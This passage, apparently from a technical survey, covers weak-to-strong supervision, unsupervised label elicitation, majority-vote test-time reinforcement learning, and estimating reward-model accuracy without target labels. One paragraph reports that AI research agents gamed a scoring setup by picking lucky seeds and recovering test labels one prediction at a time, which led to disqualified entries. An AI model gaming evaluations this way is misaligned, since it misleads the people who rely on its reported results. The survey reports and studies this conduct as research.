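These are the student's worst results over five runs. The student corrected the teacher on negative reviews but not on positive ones, where the measured expansion was weaker. It did much better than guessing on the reviews with no labels. A developer could estimate expansion from a finite sample, but only with true labels, so they couldn't check it on hard tasks that people can't judge.

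### An automated search for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents, each running Claude Opus 4.6, try to raise the PGR on chat preferences. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

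Several of the agents' methods combine the weak labels with the student's predictions. One of them, which scored 0.78, treats the student's initial prediction as a prior probability and the teacher's label as unreliable evidence. For example, suppose the student gives response A a 90% chance of being better, but a teacher that is right 70% of the time labels B as better. A's weight is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and B's is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so the new label gives A a 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 79% chance. The method trains the student on these new labels, then repeats the calculation with the student's improved predictions. It can correct the teacher only when the student's initial predictions are informative.

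The figure of 0.97 is probably too high an estimate for new data. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time, so the test set served as a validation set. Some agents picked lucky random seeds, and some worked out the true labels of individual test examples by changing one prediction at a time. The researchers disqualified entries where they detected cheating, and tried two methods on other tasks, changing only the settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code, where the student's initial judgements were much weaker.

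Transfer to a larger model failed: on preference data for Claude Sonnet 4, one method improved accuracy by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that scored 0.78, so the best method may not have been tested at that scale. They attribute the failure to weak signals from the base model, which they had asked only to answer with a single letter, A or B.

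### Searching for labels that fit together

A developer can also do without a teacher. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a method that searches for labels a pre-trained model finds mutually predictable. For a reward model, it works as follows:

1. Give a few comparisons, such as eight, random labels.
2. Pick another comparison, show the model the labelled ones, and choose the label it considers most likely.
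3. Resolve any contradictions, such as labels that rank A above B and also B above A.
4. Keep the change if it raises the score below. Otherwise, keep it with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the (negative) change in score.
5. Repeat, revising earlier labels too, and then fine-tune the model on the result.

The score for a set of labels is

U = α·Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions).

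The constant α sets the weight on predictability. The search sometimes accepts changes that lower the score, so it can escape from poor early labels, but it does this less often as the temperature T falls. It would accept a drop of 5 in the score 61% of the time at T = 10, but less than 1% of the time at T = 1.

| Task | Accuracy with the method's labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
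| Checking maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (true labels) |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (true labels) |
| Choosing the better response | 68.0% | 65.5% (one human rater per pair) |

Prompting the same models without examples often did no better than guessing on these tasks, so the search made them more useful. Three controls help explain why. Labels with the same accuracy but random errors gave worse results, probably because they agree less with how the model already represents the task. Starting the search from entirely wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately. Without the check for contradictions, the search on response pairs almost always gave every example the same label.

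In a fourth test, the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, without telling the model. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem favours the sun. The unlabelled examples had helped the model settle on a concept it already had, but they couldn't supply a new one. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains this theoretically by treating the pre-trained model as a prior over possible behaviours, and the search as a way to find behaviour that is jointly probable under that prior. The search is therefore unlikely to select a preference that the prior makes improbable, such as one for the sun.

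The method has also worked on a larger scale. Claude Sonnet 4's base model labelled 5,000 comparisons this way, and a reward model trained on them produced an assistant about as good, on average, as one trained with human labels. Another Anthropic reward model scored it higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. In all these experiments, the model labelled examples of the same general kind as the test examples, so the results don't show that consistency can extend a judgement from easy tasks to hard ones.

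### Rewarding the majority answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement among a model's own answers as the reward for reinforcement learning. The model writes 64 responses to each unlabelled question, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. Each response gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if not. The model trains on 32 of the responses, and later rounds take new votes over the updated model's responses.

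Voting can turn a weak model into a fairly good labeller. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 20% of the time and many others rarely, the right answer wins a vote among 64 sampled answers about 87% of the time. If the two percentages are swapped, it wins only about 13% of the time.

Zuo and colleagues trained on the questions of each test without their answers, then measured accuracy on the same questions:

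| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 12.9% → 40.2% | 4.6% → 10.0% |
| AMC (competition maths) | 35.6% → 68.1% | 23.3% → 32.3% |
| MATH-500 (mixed maths) | 46.7% → 83.4% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% → 27.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

The gains on mathematics are large, but training on one test also substantially improved Qwen's results on the others. Much of the benefit must therefore come from a general improvement, such as more reliable working, and the particular hard questions may matter less. Comparing these results with the same training on unlabelled easy questions would help to separate the two effects.

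There is some evidence that the method does more than teach a model to repeat its first majority answer. After training, single answers were more accurate than the original model's majority vote. On AMC, the majority vote also became more accurate during training, so later pseudo-labels were better than earlier ones. But the model can only reinforce answers it already produces. Mistral-Nemo solved 0.8% of the AIME problems before training and none afterwards.

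### When the most popular answer is wrong

The same feedback can make a mistake permanent. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time, and each round of training doubles the odds of whichever answer wins the vote. After three rounds, the model gives the wrong answer 84% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this failure, in which a popular wrong answer is rewarded and its share of the vote grows each round.

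*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the most common answer is often wrong on complex problems, where the majority may share a systematic bias. A vote also discards information. A win by 33 to 31 gives the winning answer the same rewards as a win by 64 to 0, although the narrow win is much weaker evidence of which answer is right.

One response is to trust only clear majorities. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when agreement is weak. Its method therefore rewards an answer only under strict conditions and uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how the vote's reliability varies between prompts, and notes that the field has lacked a formal account of when majority-vote labels can be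 trusted. Stricter voting rules still accept confident mistakes, as confidence thresholds do in self-training.

Checking answers with a tool can catch some of those errors, because a calculation or a program's output provides evidence from outside the model. A reward-model developer could use such checks on mathematics and code, but no tool can decide which of two contracts a rater would prefer. Voting on preferences also has the same weakness as self-training on them, since with only two possible answers, all the mistaken votes go to the same one.

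## How can anyone tell whether adaptation worked without target labels?

A developer who adapts the reward model to the log of user requests has to choose between the source-only baseline and the adapted model. Both may be right on 98% of held-out short answers, because adaptation mainly changes what a model does on other inputs. Their error rates on contracts and programs could still differ widely. Several methods estimate target accuracy from unlabelled data, but they tend to be too optimistic when the shift is large, and adaptation can make their estimates worse. A few well-chosen target labels are usually a more reliable way to tell which model is better.

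Looking through a model's outputs is a poor substitute for labels. In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) asked 20 people to improve a language model's labelling by revising their prompts, with no correct labels to check against. After four or more rounds, only nine had made the labels more accurate.

### Why every estimate needs an assumption

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved that estimating the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is as hard as finding the best classifier. If a method could correctly measure the accuracy of any classifier, a developer could recover every label by flipping one prediction at a time and checking whether the accuracy rose. The impossibility theorems for adaptation therefore apply to accuracy estimation too.

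Different assumptions about the shift also give different error estimates from the same data. Under covariate shift, the developer reweights source mistakes by how common each input is in the target. Under label shift, the developer reweights them by how common each label is. Garg and colleagues give an example in which both assumptions fit the data perfectly but imply different error rates. The covariate-shift method also has no source mistakes to reweight for target inputs that the source data doesn't cover.

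Reweighting can fail on language models even when the new inputs look familiar. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) used a reweighting method to predict accuracy on altered competition mathematics problems. The predictions were too high when only surface details such as the numbers had changed, and further off when the logic had also changed.

### Carrying a confidence threshold to the target

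Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which assumes that one confidence threshold works for both source and target. Let c(x) be the model's confidence in its answer. ATC chooses the threshold t on held-out source data so that

P_S(c(x) < t) = ε_S,

and then estimates the target error as

ε̂_T = P_T(c(x) < t).

Suppose the reward model makes 20 mistakes on 1,000 held-out short comparisons. The developer sorts the comparisons by confidence and sets t just above the 20 lowest values, say at 60%, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.4. The 20 comparisons below t need not be the ones the model got wrong. If 15% of the comparisons in the log fall below 60%, the estimated target error is 15%. The true error in the running example is 27.2%, so this estimate would be too low by almost half.

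The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The simpler methods use the model's average confidence as the estimate of its accuracy, or the rate at which two trained models disagree as the estimate of its error.

| Target | ATC | Average confidence | Disagreement of two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs of ImageNet classes | 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
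| Product reviews by new reviewers | 1.6 | 2.4 | 17.9 |
| Living-17, same varieties | 4.2 | 10.5 | 9.9 |
| Living-17, new varieties | 11.4 | 26.1 | 23.5 |
| Nonliving-26, new varieties | 18.3 | 29.9 | 29.6 |

ATC is clearly the best of the three, but its error grows when the target contains varieties of animal or object that the labelled data lacks. Of the targets in the table, these are the most like the part of a broad target that the labelled data doesn't cover.

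Garg and colleagues also analyse a simple model to show when the threshold carries over. In a version with invented numbers, the better response in each comparison leads in quality by an amount spread evenly between 0 and 10. The reward model adds 2 to this lead if the better response is also the friendlier one, and subtracts 2 if it isn't. It therefore makes a mistake only when the better response is less friendly and leads by less than 2. If the better response is friendlier in 90% of source comparisons, the source error is 10% × 20% = 2%, and ATC sets its threshold at a score difference of 1.

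Now suppose the better response is friendlier in only 10% of target comparisons. The true error rises to 90% × 20% = 18%, and ATC's estimate is also 18%. But if the target responses are also closer in quality, with the better one leading by at most 2, the true error is 90% and the estimate is only 45%, because half of the mistakes have score differences above 1 and ATC counts them as correct. Two competent drafts of a contract, for example, could well differ less in quality than a good and a bad short answer.

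### Agreement between independently trained models

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use a set of models trained on the same task. On many shifts, the models' source and target accuracies lie close to a straight line after a standard rescaling:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a·Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹ stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. Fitting this line directly would take target labels. But Baek and colleagues found that when accuracy follows such a line, the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree follows almost the same one:

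Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a·Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b.

Measuring agreement needs no labels, so the developer can fit a and b to the agreement rates and then apply them to source accuracy. For example, suppose one pair of reward models agrees on 90% of source comparisons and 70% of target comparisons, and another pair agrees on 95% and 79%. The line through these points has a ≈ 0.78 and b ≈ −0.47. For a model with 98% source accuracy, the line gives 0.78 × 2.05 − 0.47 ≈ 1.13, which corresponds to a target accuracy of 87%.

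The agreement rates provide a check on the method, because if they don't lie close to a line, accuracy probably doesn't either. The table gives average errors in percentage points for a refined version of the method that also uses each model's own agreement with the others. R² measures how well a line fits the agreement rates, with 1 being a perfect fit.

| Target | R² | Agreement method | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
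| New photographs of ImageNet classes | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Land use from satellites | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Tumour slides | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

In earlier tests on wildlife photographs, adaptation gained less than three points. An estimate that is typically off by five points can't confirm a gain that small unless its errors for the adapted and unadapted models happen to cancel.

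According to *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), fine-tuning runs that start from the same weights and differ only in the order or choice of training examples agree too often on the target, which makes the estimates too high. Starting each run from a different random head largely fixes this. On a shift from Wikipedia questions to Reddit questions, the average relative error was 3.5% with different heads, 9.6% with different data orders and 13.9% with different subsets of the data. Reward models usually start with a random head, so the fix requires little beyond the extra runs. The tests covered classification and question answering, not preferences, and the method was unreliable for models used without fine-tuning.

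### How adaptation can spoil the estimates

Feature alignment removes the evidence that these estimates rely on. When source and target features have identical distributions, the model's confidences do too, so the same share of examples falls below ATC's threshold in both. The estimated target error then equals the source error. For a perfectly aligned reward model with 2% source error, the estimate would be 2% even if the model were wrong about every contract.

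Self-training causes a similar problem by raising confidence on target inputs whether or not the pseudo-labels are right. In the earlier example with three groups, it made the model wrong on all the contracts instead of 60% of them. The model would also be more confident about them, so ATC's accuracy estimate would rise. Training several models might not expose the mistake, because they could all start with the same bias towards friendly responses and end up agreeing on the wrong answer.

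Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, tested estimators on adapted image models as well as source-only ones. They also developed a more cautious method. For two classifiers h and h′, let

Δ(h, h′) = P_T(h ≠ h′) − P_S(h ≠ h′).

If h′ is the true labelling rule, this is exactly the increase in h's error from source to target. The rule is unknown, so they train a critic, a simple classifier that agrees with h on the source and disagrees with it as often as possible on the target. If the true rule produces no larger gap than the critic, then, apart from a small allowance for sampling,

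ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + Δ(h, critic).

The Ben-David bound covers every pair of classifiers, whereas this one covers only the model in use and restricts the critic to be linear. The table separates models trained adversarially, with DANN or a similar method, from the rest. An estimate is "safe" if the true error is no higher than the estimated error.

| Method | Average gap, other models | Average gap, adversarial models | Safe, other models | Safe, adversarial models |
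|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 10.8 points | 12% | 2% |
| ATC | 6.7 points | 8.4 points | 30% | 18% |
| Critic using the model's outputs | 15.0 points | 9.4 points | 99% | 75% |
| Critic using the model's features | 28.1 points | 19.2 points | 100% | 100% |

ATC overestimated accuracy about 70% of the time on the other models and 82% of the time on the adversarial ones. Rosenfeld and Garg also found that earlier methods underestimated error by more when the true error was higher, which is when a warning matters most.

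The critic is safer, but alignment can also make its error bound too low. In the earlier example with two coordinates, the encoder could keep the wrong coordinate and still match the source and target features perfectly. Any critic using only that coordinate disagrees with the model equally often on source and target data, so the bound is 0%, while the true error on a broad target with s = 0.1 is 90%.

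Another difficulty is that a broad target includes inputs the labelled data covers, and the critic has to both agree and disagree with the model on them. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) uses a domain classifier to find this overlap and correct for it. Its estimates were closer to the true error, and its bounds remained reliable.

### Asking a second language model

A model trained separately may not share the reward model's mistakes. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how unlikely an answer's text is under a second model, which can expose the first model's confident errors. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the predictions of the model under test with those of an outside foundation model and uses the result in place of true labels.

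However, different language models often make the same mistakes. When two models are both wrong about which of two answers is better, they always agree, because there is only one wrong choice. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models from different companies gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and more accurate models tended to have more correlated errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

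A small labelled set can correct an accuracy estimate for an automated judge's mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) measures the judge's error rates on right and wrong answers, then uses them to adjust the accuracy estimated from its verdicts. The earlier method for estimating label proportions uses a classifier's error rates in much the same way. The correction still works if true accuracy differs between the labelled set and the target data, but error rates measured on short answers may not hold for contracts.

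### Finding the questions that labels should answer

Unlabelled data can't show which of two rules is right, but it can show where they differ. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use this in a method called DivDis:

1. Train one network with several heads, each of which has to fit the source labels.
2. At the same time, train the heads to make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled target inputs.
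3. Label the few target inputs on which the heads disagree most.
4. Keep the head that gets the most of them right.

The training loss is

L = Σ L_source(f_i) + λ₁·Σ I(f_i; f_j) + λ₂·Σ KL(p_i ‖ p).

I(f_i; f_j) is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the target data, which is zero when the predictions are independent. The last term keeps each head's label proportions p_i close to an expected value p, so that no head gives every input the same label. The heads are trained to be independent rather than to always disagree, because a head that reverses every prediction of another still relies on the same feature.

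The first DivDis demonstration has almost the same layout as the two-coordinate example, with labels in only two of the four quadrants. An ordinary network learns one rule. The two DivDis heads start out alike, then learn rules based on different features. One label from an unlabelled quadrant is then enough to choose between them.

In a harder test, the labelled photographs showed waterbirds only over water and landbirds only over land, while the target also included the other combinations. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst combination. Two independently trained models reached 34.8%, and using labels to choose between them raised accuracy only to 36.0%, so most of the gain came from making the heads differ. DivDis with four target labels did better than two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

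On the tumour slides from WILDS, DivDis scored 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for Noisy Student. But Lee and colleagues left contrastive pre-training out of the comparison, and it had reached 91.4% in the WILDS tests. DivDis also normally uses 16 target labels to choose a head. On photographs of celebrities, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, while a rival method reached 81.1% when its settings were tuned on labels for each group.

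In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that DivDis works best when the misleading rule is right on half of the unlabelled inputs. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points with other mixes of unlabelled data. Using the second-best pre-trained model instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and adding more heads did not help.

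On a broad target, the loss can penalise the pair of heads the developer needs. With balanced labels, independent heads agree on half of the inputs. If the labelled data covers only 10% of the target (s = 0.1) and a shortcut is wrong on every uncovered input, the right head and the shortcut head agree on only that 10%. The loss would penalise this pair because the heads are not independent.

### Many heads on one reward model

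*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to reward models. Its method, HyRe, trains 100 heads on the same preferences and adds a different fixed random network to each so that they don't become alike. It then weights head k in proportion to e^(−m_k), where m_k is the number of mistakes that head makes on a few labelled target comparisons. After five labels, a head with one mistake has about 20 times the weight of a head with four.

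The results on RewardBench, with labels from each of its component data sets, were:

| Model | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| HyRe with 1 label per data set | 86.5% | 94.3% |
| HyRe with 5 labels per data set | 88.5% | 94.7% |
| HyRe with 10 labels per data set | 89.7% | 95.0% |

Ten labels per data set improved results by about one point. On four WILDS data sets, including product reviews and wildlife photographs, HyRe did no better than weighting the heads equally. The method seems to help more when people disagree about the criterion than when the inputs are new. Unlike DivDis, it doesn't use unlabelled target data to make the heads differ, so all 100 heads may make the same mistake about contracts.

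### What 100 random target labels reveal

The most direct test is to draw comparisons at random from the log and pay raters to judge them. If n is the number of labels, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96·√(ε(1 − ε)/n).

With a true error of 27.2% and 100 labels, the margin is 8.7 points, so the developer would typically find about 27 mistakes and conclude that the error is between 18% and 36%. That range is wide, but it rules out the 2% error from the source test set. The method requires no assumption about how contracts relate to short answers, though it does require raters who can judge the contracts correctly.

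A random sample gives little information about rare kinds of input. If medical histories make up 1% of the log, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Even if the model is wrong on all of them, they add only one percentage point to the overall error. The developer can search the log for medical histories and sample them separately. If the model is right on 30 out of 30, its error on them is probably below 10%.

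The same 100 labels can compare two models more precisely if they are all drawn from cases where the models disagree. Suppose the baseline and the adapted model give different answers on 15% of the log, and the adapted model is right in two thirds of those cases. It then corrects 10% of the comparisons and gets 5% wrong that the baseline had right, a net gain of 5 points. With 100 labels drawn from the whole log, the margin of error on this gain is 7.5 points, so the developer couldn't be sure that adaptation had helped. With 100 labels drawn only from the disagreements, the margin is 2.8 points. It is smaller because the developer can measure the 15% on the unlabelled log and needs labels only to estimate how often each model is right when they disagree.

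Active testing is a more general way to choose which examples to label, and it corrects the estimate so that it still represents the whole pool. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, choose examples using a second model that takes little compute. This model can be smaller than the one being tested and doesn't need retraining as labels arrive. They measured performance more accurately with fewer labels than standard practice. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends the approach to generated answers and tests it with as few as 70 labels.

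The labelled responses should also come from the language model being trained. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning uses a reward model only on the current language model's responses, so accuracy on a benchmark of other responses can be misleading. A developer may therefore need new labels as the language model changes. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) suggests labelling cases that a good policy is likely to reach and that the reward model is uncertain about.

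### Declining to answer

A developer can also skip adaptation and let the model abstain. If it abstained on every comparison unlike the labelled data, as in PQ learning, about 90% of the log would go to raters, including many comparisons the model would have judged correctly.

Abstaining on low confidence keeps more of them. If a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs λ and abstaining scores 0, then a model that is right with probability p should answer when

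p > λ/(1 + λ),

a rule that *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives for models with well-calibrated confidence. With λ = 1 the threshold is 50%, so a reward model would never abstain, because its confidence in the response it prefers is always at least 50%. With λ = 4 the threshold is 80%. But if the model is 90% confident about contracts and right only 70% of the time, it will answer them all and lose half a point on each, on average.

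Thresholds set on one kind of data can fail badly on another. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) studies a small classifier that decides when a video model has seen enough to answer. On a new benchmark, its decisions were 13.8% accurate with the original threshold and 86.8% accurate with one chosen using target labels. Classifiers trained to detect wrong answers can also transfer poorly. In *Circe* (2026), two such methods scored between 46% and 58% on new tasks, where 50% is chance. Signals that needed no labels did somewhat better.

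Two papers report some progress within familiar data. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trained a selector that showed more answers to trivia questions, with a lower error rate among those shown, though the tests covered only one family of models and short English questions. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number, and rejecting comparisons with uncertain scores made the remaining decisions more accurate.

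A reward model can't always abstain, since choosing the best of several responses means scoring each one. *Diffusion Reward Models* instead ranks responses by a cautious estimate, which is lower when the predicted scores are more spread out. This protects against errors on contracts only if the spread is wider for contracts that the model misjudges, and checking that requires labelled contracts.
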